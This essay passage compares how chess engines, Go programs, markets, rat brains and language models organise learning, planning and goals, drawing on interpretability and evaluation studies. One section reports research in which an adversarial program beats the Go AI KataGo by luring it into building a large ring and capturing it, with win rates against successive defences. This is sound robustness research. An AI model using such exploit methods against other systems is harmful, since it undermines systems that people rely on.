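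This combination of competence and limited memory is a better argument for inner structure than the theorem alone. But it doesn't follow that the system stores the probabilities in one place or has a separate planner that uses them. Zhihui Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains how a single predictor could both model the world and choose actions. Suppose a robot's log records 50 pushes of a box, 35 of which moved it, and 50 pulls, 10 of which moved it. The log supplies a policy (push half the time), a world model (pushing works 70 per cent of the time) and an inference from effect to cause (a box that has moved was probably pushed, since that was true in 35 cases out of 45). A network that learned to fill in any missing entry in such a log would predict both actions and their effects, without a separate part for either.

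Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training, in which developers reward good actions without building in a world model. If general agents have to learn a world model anyway, developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning one. They are right about this, but the theorem applies equally to agents with and without an explicit model, so it gives no reason to expect agents with one to perform better. The case for LeCun's separate module has to rest on other advantages, such as faster learning or plans that people can inspect.

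### The cost of planning afresh

There is also pressure in the opposite direction, because using a stored response takes less computation than making a new plan. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* explains that a system that learns its responses does most of the computation in advance and reuses the results each time it responds.

In an environment with five actions and five possible outcomes for each, looking three steps ahead without shortcuts means considering 25³ = 15,625 branches. Preparing a response for each of 20 states means considering 312,500 branches. If the agent makes more than 20 decisions with the same goal, planning each one afresh takes more computation than preparing the responses in advance, and 1,000 decisions would require considering more than 15 million branches.

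A stored response combines knowledge, goals and planning, which LeCun's design keeps separate. For example, someone who leaves home at 7.40 every morning is relying on the train timetable, her wish to be at work by nine and a calculation that combined them. Once the habit works, she can forget all three, and she never has to learn about trains to anywhere else. Training that rewards only good actions will tend to produce systems that blend knowledge, goals and planning in this way, since nothing in the reward requires them to be separate.

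As in the coin game, the disadvantage appears when the goal changes. If her office starts opening at ten, her habit of leaving at 7.40 is no guide to when she should leave. In the numerical example, if the goal changed after every ten decisions, planning each decision would take 156,250 branches, and preparing a full set of responses for each goal would take twice as many.

The more efficient organisation therefore depends on how many goals a system faces and how long each one lasts. An agent with one stable goal can be much more efficient if it blends everything together. An agent that must handle a very wide range of goals, like those in Richens and colleagues' theorem, can't store a response for each, so it has good reason to keep its knowledge in a reusable form. Many systems probably fall in between. LeCun's own design turns frequently repeated plans into trained responses, and some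 chess networks trained to choose moves directly also seem to look ahead.

Changing a system's goal is a useful test of how far it has blended its knowledge with that goal, because a system that has stored only responses to the old goal will need retraining. A system that adapts without retraining may have kept its knowledge separate from its goal, or its training may already have included the new goal, and its behaviour alone might not show which.

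## Looking for the parts in chess programs, markets and brains

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as their example of a system that predicts and the chess program Stockfish as their example of one that steers. We know a good deal about how these two systems and the human brain work internally, so we can check whether the three have as little in common as Yudkowsky and Soares think, and whether each has parts for learning, deliberation and motivation.

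### How Stockfish chooses a move

According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 on a rating list for chess programs on 19 April 2026, and its rival Leela Chess Zero was rated 3444. The list uses the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available game points.

Stockfish chooses moves by searching. It tries a move on an internal board, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, assuming that each side will pick its best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six turns ahead would mean checking 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of this work. Suppose the program has found that a knight move keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then tries a bishop move and finds that the first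 reply it checks wins a rook for the opponent. It can reject the bishop move without checking the other 29 replies, because this one already makes the bishop move worse than the knight move.

The search can rarely reach the end of the game, so the program has to judge the positions where it stops. Early versions used human-written rules, such as points for each piece and for a safe king. Stockfish 16 uses a small, very fast neural network instead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that this network learned from the judgements of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb.

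Stockfish's search is much like a deliberation module. The program's learning took place on the developers' computers before anyone downloaded it, and it does not learn from the games users play against it.

Its motivation is harder to locate. The programmers wrote into the search that giving checkmate is the best result and suffering it the worst. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, they could reverse those two scores in minutes. But the evaluation network would still score losing a queen as very bad, which would mislead the search. Reversing the network's scores wouldn't fully fix this, because the network learned them from games in which players try to give checkmate, and opponents would now be trying to avoid giving it. So the aim is partly in a few lines of code and partly mixed in with the program's chess knowledge.

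### Programs that learn from their own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Leela follows the same principles, but *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Leela's code is open and that volunteers around the world keep training the program.

Both programs use a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy to choose which lines to explore and the value to evaluate the resulting positions. It visits promising moves more often, and the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits, and the value learns to predict the winner. Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a 10 per cent chance,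 but 240 of the search's 400 visits go to it. Training then pushes the policy towards 60 per cent. Training thus gradually turns the results of deliberation into stored responses, much as LeCun proposed for his design.

Ruoss and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by running a tournament between programs with and without search:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 search steps |
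|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 Elo points to the better of AlphaZero's networks and 440 to the better of Leela's. That is a large difference, since a player with a 440-point lead should score about 93 per cent. But Leela's value network, which only compares the positions one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so better stored knowledge can make up for much of the missing search.

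Stockfish began with search and later added a neural network trained to evaluate positions, while AlphaZero and Leela combined the two from the start. Someone who thinks intelligence is a certain organisation of parts could cite this as evidence that strong chess requires both, but the evidence is weak because engineers copy what works. Stockfish's type of network, for example, came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

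### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues also built a network that plays chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce those estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest estimated chance of winning, without trying out replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

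The chess program solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it couldn't have done this by looking up stored positions, as Block's machine looks up conversations.

The rating needs two qualifications. Against other programs on Lichess the network's rating was only 2299, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or because people tend to resign lost positions and programs don't. The network also had help finishing games. When its five best moves all appeared to be winning, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check them and choose one. Without this help, the network could switch from one winning plan to another and never finish either, because it had no memory of its earlier moves and its training data gave every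 forced checkmate the same score of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five.

A lack of chess knowledge doesn't fully explain this weakness, since the network correctly evaluated its position as winning. A program that searches can follow a plan through because on every turn it recalculates where the plan leads. But a network can sometimes recognise something that would take a very deep search to establish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. One of Leela's newer networks correctly evaluated such a position as a draw and found the only move that kept it drawn.

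### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays without explicit search may still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's policy network, run without Leela's search. The network passes information through 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see what it stores for each square at each layer.

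The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, because a player is more likely to need look-ahead in difficult positions. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network works out that sequence, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

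Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence for this:

- Replacing the numbers for one square with numbers from a slightly altered position had a large effect when that square was the destination of the player's next move but one (h4 in the example). In the tenth layer this typically did enough damage to cut the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the squares with no special role, even the most important one in each puzzle mattered much less.
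- One small component often carried information from the later move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that kind, could cut the probability of the right move from 50 to 18 per cent or less, and did comparable damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple program that read the network's internal numbers could identify the destination of the later move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

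The first two results are stronger evidence than the third because changing the information about a later move changed the network's decision, whereas a network might contain such information without using it. Still, Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favoured look-ahead, examined only one line of play in each and couldn't describe the network's full procedure.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced how a newer Leela network evaluates several candidate moves at once along largely separate internal pathways.

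So deliberation can exist without a deliberation module. Nobody programmed look-ahead into the network, and the components that carry it out are spread through its layers and probably do other jobs as well. Someone who inspected only the design would have seen no search in it and wrongly concluded that the system just reacts.

### Solutions the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but not at the last one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found worked in these puzzles too.

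The right move usually gave up material, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they altered the network's internal numbers to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

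Lin and colleagues examined a position in which the newer network could have given checkmate in one move. It assigned that move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it assigned to a pawn capture. They traced the mistake partly to the network overweighting defensive considerations around one of its own pawns.

Explicit search largely makes up for these failures, since the full Leela program finds the dropped solutions when it has enough time. This is a good reason to have both kinds of deliberation. It also means finding one mechanism inside a system isn't enough to predict how the system will behave, because another mechanism may override it.

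### The gap in superhuman Go programs

A high rating isn't enough to predict how a system will behave either. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

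The attacking program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to play well above human level. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

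The attacker is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but further training produced new attackers that won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others:

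| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More again, with examples from two newer attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network, a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues tested the May 2023 version, and Tseng and colleagues tested the rest. KataGo's developer had suggested that its original kind of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, might evaluate small groups well but fail on large rings. The transformer's defeat counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program trained this way mostly plays against its own style and may never face positions that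 expose its weaknesses.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026. But he started with a two-stone advantage, and 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls him the first player to win an official game against it even with that advantage.

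A defender of the capacity view can treat ring positions as more situations to score, like the full container in the coin game. Wang and colleagues did find the gap from results, by letting another program try different ways of playing. But the gap had gone unnoticed for about three years while many enthusiasts and professionals used the program that had it. A tester who knows only that a system scores well has little idea where to look for such gaps.

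### How prices pool information

Markets can combine information that no single person has. The economist Friedrich Hayek used tin as an example in 1945. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. People who use tin then use less or switch to something else, without having to know why the price rose.

A small betting market shows how this can work as prediction. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Ann has £60 and thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent. Ben has £40 and thinks it is 30 per cent. If both bet so as to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money:

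0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The ticket costs 60p, which implies a forecast that neither Ann nor Ben holds. If it rains, Ann ends the day with £80 and Ben with £20, and the next day's ticket costs 70p. If it stays dry, Ann ends with £30 and Ben with £70, and the next day's ticket costs 45p. Both prices assume that Ann and Ben keep their opinions.

The market has learned, in the sense that experience has changed how it will perform later, although neither trader has changed their mind. Money has moved to the trader who predicted better, who now has more influence on the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock described this kind of market in 2012 and showed how well it learns. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the market's total loss can never exceed Ann's by more than 0.51, or Ben's by more than 0.92, however many days they bet. These limits are the negative logarithms of their starting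 shares. So the market soon does about as well per day as the better trader, and nobody has to know in advance who that is.

Real prices are harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's price of a Microsoft share is a decent guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who knew better could get rich by correcting it. They acknowledge that people occasionally do, such as Warren Buffett, who made $12 billion in six years by buying into Bank of America in 2011. But he was right about one company among thousands, and almost nobody beats the market on most of them.

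This is good evidence that share prices are hard to improve on, but a share price isn't a probability. It combines forecasts of many years' profits with interest rates and people's dislike of risk. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, so someone who read the chance of a fire directly from the premium would overestimate it. A market in which tickets pay £1 if an event happens is easier to check for accuracy, but attitudes to risk can affect its prices too.

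### A market without a single goal

Markets also affect what happens. When the price of tin rises, some people open mines and others use less tin, much as if someone were managing the supply. But nobody has to choose the overall result, and it is hard to say what the market is steering towards.

John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* uses markets to question the link between avoiding waste and having a utility function. Traders quickly remove any easy way to take money from a market, but a market usually doesn't behave like a single person with fixed preferences.

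A committee of two shows why. Ada wants as much coffee as possible and Ben as much tea. They own 3 bags of each, and either can veto a trade. Ben vetoes a swap for 5 bags of coffee and 2 of tea. If they had started with 5 and 2, Ada would have vetoed the swap back. If the committee were indifferent between the two, it would trade its 3 and 3 for 6 bags of coffee and 2 of tea, since 6 and 2 is better than 5 and 2. Ben vetoes that trade too, so no utility function fits the committee's choices.

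Nobody can exploit the committee, though. It accepts a trade only if neither member loses and at least one gains, so no series of trades can leave it with only part of what it started with. It violates the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it neither prefers one of the two holdings nor is indifferent between them. So if "inefficient" means open to exploitation, Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in calling every chooser who doesn't fit the theorem inefficient.

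A market also has a kind of memory that a utility function leaves out. Ann and Ben's price was 70p after rain and 45p after a dry day, although their opinions were the same in both cases. Who has the money depends on what happened earlier, so two markets with the same traders and goods can make different choices.

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued against relying too much on this, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose Ada and Ben know they will soon receive one of two equally likely offers: 5 bags of coffee and 2 of tea, or 2 of coffee and 5 of tea. If they keep their vetoes, they will refuse either one and stay at 3 bags of each. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each can expect an average of 3.5 bags of their favourite drink. A committee bound by this agreement behaves more as if it had the single goal of maximising the total number of bags.

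So a group can avoid being exploited without having a single goal, but its members often have a reason to agree on one. Two people can make such a deal fairly easily, but millions of investors who will never meet can't, so we shouldn't expect the stock market to acquire a single goal this way.

### Whether a market's intelligence is borrowed

Jones borrowed the skill of two grandmasters by relaying moves between them. The stock market seems similar, since its prices would be worthless if all the traders and their computers stopped working. The traders learn about companies, work out what will happen and want to make money, so the learning, deliberation and motivation are already in them.

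But the market does more than relay opinions, since nobody's own estimate was 60p. The rules of trading also account for some of a market's performance. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran simulated markets in which programs made random offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. These markets achieved almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders. However, getting goods to the people who value them most is much easier than forecasting profits, and random traders have no information for a price to combine.

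A market therefore gets its information from the traders but combines it in its own way. On the capacity view, it is natural to judge the market together with its traders, just as we judge a brain together with its neurons. On the architecture view, it matters that traders are already intelligent and neurons aren't. On either view, the stock market is a weaker example than Stockfish of intelligence without human parts, because so much of it consists of human brains.

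### Separating habit from planning in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for separate parts in the brain by combining a behavioural test with surgery. The test, called a devaluation experiment, works like the coin game with the full container. A rat learns to press a lever for a food, and the researchers then make the food unappealing by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the rat ill after it eats the food. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but no food. A rat that presses as much as before is acting from habit.

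Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau combined this test with damage to the front of the brain in 2003. Each rat learned one response over many sessions and another over only a few. Healthy rats showed the usual effect of long training, and damage changed it in different ways depending on where it was:

| Rats | Briefly trained response | Heavily trained response |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Adjusts to the food's new value | Carries on from habit |
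| Damaged prelimbic cortex | Carries on from habit | Carries on from habit |
| Damaged infralimbic cortex | Adjusts | Adjusts |

Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found a similar division deeper in the brain, in the striatum. Rats with damage towards its outer side kept planning when they would normally have formed a habit, while rats with damage nearer the middle acted out of habit.

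These results are much stronger evidence for separate parts than results from only one kind of damage would be. Damage to the infralimbic cortex made rats more flexible, so habit must depend on tissue that planning can do without. If damage had only ever made rats less flexible, planning might just be harder than habit and so fail first in any injured brain.

The prelimbic cortex seems to help rats learn what their actions lead to, and other regions can then use that knowledge. In 2005 Sean Ostlund and Balleine found that damaging it before training prevented rats from adjusting, but damaging it after training didn't. Calling it the brain's planning module would therefore be too simple. The effect of long training has also been hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

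Motivation is a third ingredient in the same experiment. Hunger depends heavily on the hypothalamus, part of what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. But being full affects how much a rat presses the lever only if the rat connects the food's lower value with pressing. Rats that press from habit keep pressing for food they no longer want, and usually refuse it when someone offers it.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

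Nobody has a wiring diagram of the brain that explains what each part does, so it is hard to know how far to trust such methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried them on a detailed simulation of the 6502, a chip that engineers already understand. The 6502 dates from the 1970s, has about 3,500 transistors and ran early Apple and Atari computers. The simulated chip ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which served as its behaviour.

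They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 or so stopped none. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Engineers know that each transistor does a tiny job, such as helping to add two digits, and that a game fails if it needs that job to start. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

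Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in the display. A statistical search for common patterns in all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip is organised into a part that interprets instructions, a part that does arithmetic and registers that hold numbers between operations.

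This is a serious warning about inferring parts from damage, but brains differ from chips. A brain usually survives the loss of a single cell, and neuroscientists damage whole regions. The three games were also poor tests, because Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program in the computer's memory, not in the chip. Jonas and Kording might have learned more by comparing tasks that required different amounts of arithmetic. Devaluation experiments do something similar, starting with two specific accounts of why a rat presses a lever and creating a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

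Researchers can also inspect and alter neural networks much more fully than brains. Jenner and colleagues could read every number in Leela's network, change one and run the same position again. They established that the network looks ahead, but even with this access they could not determine exactly how.

### Whether a goal is a part

In most of these systems, motivation has been harder to locate than learning or deliberation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we shouldn't expect to find a goal as a separate part. On his account, an observer takes the "intentional stance" when she predicts a system's behavior by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. If the predictions are good, the system has those goals, whatever else is true of its insides. The pattern in its behavior is real, because an observer who ignored it would predict worse or have to do far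 more work.

In *Rich Sutton*, his notes on an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, Matuschak applies this to a thermostat. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. Sutton concludes that a system seeks goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Whether the thermostat has a goal therefore depends partly on who is trying to understand it.

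LeCun's design, with its separate cost module, reflects the opposite view, that a goal is a part one can locate. A thermostat also seems to fit this view, because it has a dial. Turning the dial from 19 to 21 degrees changes the room temperature the thermostat brings about and leaves the rest of the heating system unchanged.

The two views differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the dial is at 19, but the sensor reads three degrees too high, so the house stays at 16. A resident who never sees the dial can predict the temperature correctly by assuming the thermostat is aiming for 16. The technician says it is aiming for 19 and misreading the temperature. As long as nobody touches the thermostat, the resident and the technician make the same prediction. But if someone fits a new sensor, the house will warm to 19, as only the technician would predict.

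This favours looking for the part, at least for people who want to predict what will happen after a change. Dennett could fairly reply that the resident hadn't seen enough. An observer who had watched several thermostats having their sensors replaced would also say that this one was aiming for 19 and had a false belief about the room. And the dial counts as the goal only because it affects the temperature. If someone cut the wire behind it, it would still point to 19 but would no longer count as the goal. So a technician has to know what pattern to look for before finding the part that changes it.

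A simple thermostat may have no dial and consist of a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit at 19 degrees. Its target depends on the metals, the length of the strip and the position of the contact, and no part serves only to set it. The thermostat still keeps the house at 19, and the resident's description works as well as before.

Leela's policy network is more like the strip of metal than the dial. Its developers trained it to match a search that was trying to win, but they didn't build the goal of winning into any one part. This makes its goal ambiguous in the puzzles where it dropped the right move. In 97 per cent of them, the value output, which shares most of the same network, rated the position after the right move as more likely to win, but the policy chose a safer move. An observer could say that the network wants to win and has a habit of caution, or that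 it wants safety as well as a win. As with the faulty thermostat, we can test these descriptions by changing something. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's concern with threats, it found many more wins, which fits the first description better, though it also lost some puzzles it had solved before.

### The three examples side by side

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Stockfish, the stock market and the brain don't share a set of parts, but "very little in common" overstates the difference between chess programs and brains. Both combine quick judgements learned from experience with slower look-ahead, and both rely on the quick judgements when looking further would take too long. This similarity is at Marr's algorithmic level, so someone comparing neurons with computer code could miss it. The market looks ahead only through its traders.

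| System | What learns | What deliberates | What motivates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | The evaluation network, before release | The search | The score for checkmate, together with the trained evaluation |
| Leela with search | The network, from games against itself | The search, and some look-ahead inside the network | Winning, as the search scores it, plus a learned preference for safe moves |
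| Ruoss and colleagues' network | The network, from Stockfish's estimates | No explicit search; perhaps some internal look-ahead | The estimated chance of winning, without a preference for winning sooner |
| Stock market | The traders, and the movement of money towards those who predict well | The traders | The traders' separate goals, with no single goal overall |
| Rat brain | Many regions, with different ones needed for habits and for planning | A network that includes the prelimbic cortex and the middle of the striatum | The hypothalamus and other regions, which have little effect on a strong habit |
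| Thermostat | Nothing | Nothing | The dial or, without one, the whole device |

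## Whether results or design better predict what AI will do

A driving test takes forty minutes in one town, but the licence is valid on every road in the country. This works because people who can drive in one town can nearly always drive in another, as long experience has shown. People also use a language model's test scores to predict how it will do elsewhere, but they have much less experience to base this on.

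Researchers can also try to predict what a model will do from its design or its trained network, instead of from its results. The design is what the developers chose, such as the type of network, the training data and what the training rewards. The trained network contains billions of connection strengths that nobody chose, which researchers can inspect. Reasoning from the design and inspecting the network can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

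### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC, each testing one simple idea, such as inside and outside. The models received the coloured grids as tables of digits, one digit per colour, and had to give the missing grid and state the rule they had worked out. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it could write and run Python code. People, who worked from pictures, got 73 per cent.

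The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the digits that appeared least often and picked the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits were arbitrary labels for the colours, so the same rule could fail if someone swapped red for blue.

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The gap may be smaller, because another 19 per cent of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, so the human figure could be as high as 26 per cent. Nobody has tested whether people given tables of digits would take similar shortcuts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of cases.

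Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 worked from pictures with Python, it got 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. It often identified the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

### Asking more than once

A tester might catch such shortcuts without looking inside the model. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A defender of the capacity view can therefore recommend testing on more new grids.

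Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model with Qwen's accuracy would get all ten right on about 63 per cent of puzzles if it either fully understood each puzzle or failed it completely, and on about 1 per cent if its mistakes fell at random. The real figure lies between these, so the models probably often had rules that worked only for some grids, or applied correct rules inconsistently. Anyone can download the models tested, which lag behind the best commercial ones.

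Mondorf and colleagues also broke the scores down by the idea each puzzle tests. Qwen3.5-27B got 83 per cent of the grids right in puzzles about finding a centre, but only 33 per cent in puzzles about counting. The models generally did better with positions in the grid than with counting, ordering or comparing objects.

The figure for getting all ten grids right is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, and nobody had to look inside a network to get it. Better tests can therefore help separate reliable ability from luck, as people hope inspection will. They can also show where a model is weakest, which here was counting. But a tester has to think of the right variations first.

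### Predicting orbits without gravity

A more demanding test is how well a model learns something new. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also applied to problems that Kepler's didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

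Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets in motion. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A network that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples before it could predict the force on each planet. But after further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, this transformer predicted the rest poorly.

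Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, wrong formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one mass, but not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time it was run on predictions from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

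The network therefore failed a test of results, although its orbit scores had not suggested it would. The researchers also found cases where success on one task did carry over to another. A transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello later learned to say which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. Learning the moves had taught it something useful about the board, even though it often seemed to confuse different positions that allowed the same moves.

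In a small trial, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor predictions of force. But the models saw only ten known values for each solar system, and the researchers hadn't told them that the values were forces. The main experiment also faces an objection from *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), which argues that adapting a network to test it can corrupt the physics it had learned.

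In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. The labels didn't indicate that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and the network never fully learned which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors.

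The network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly but the forces only roughly. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. Newton's laws need only the last two positions, so someone who understood the physics and knew how many positions the design let the network use could have guessed which method it would learn.

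The design helped to predict what each network would learn. But the force-based network, which learned the deeper physics, predicted orbits less accurately than the ellipse-fitting one because noise affected it more. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike any in its training.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

No test of results can distinguish two systems that always give the same answers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied two small networks whose answers are almost the same. Each takes a position in a picture and returns a colour, and together the colours form a picture of a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the second to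 copy the first one's output, and the two skulls look identical.

Because the networks are so small, the researchers could display each neuron's activity as its own picture. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's symmetry early on and uses the same information for both sides. The copy builds the two sides from a disorderly patchwork, and they match only at the final step. By gradually changing the strength of a single connection in the Picbreeder network, the researchers could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. The same kind of change in the copy distorted the skull.

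The difference between the networks matters when someone changes them, for example by training them to draw another face. Kumar and colleagues argue that the copy would be a much worse starting point, because it has never represented faces as symmetrical. Block had only imagined systems that behave alike but work differently. These networks are a real example, although drawing a skull is far simpler than holding a conversation.

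The two networks also had the same layout of neurons and connections and differed only in the connection strengths, so knowing the layout alone would not have revealed the difference. The architecture view therefore needs to be about the organisation a system ends up with, and finding that organisation in a trained network means inspecting the network itself.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar hidden disorder. In one of their examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. They admit that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but say the disorder could still be there. That may be true, but then good results can't count against their suspicion.

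### Planning and arithmetic inside Claude

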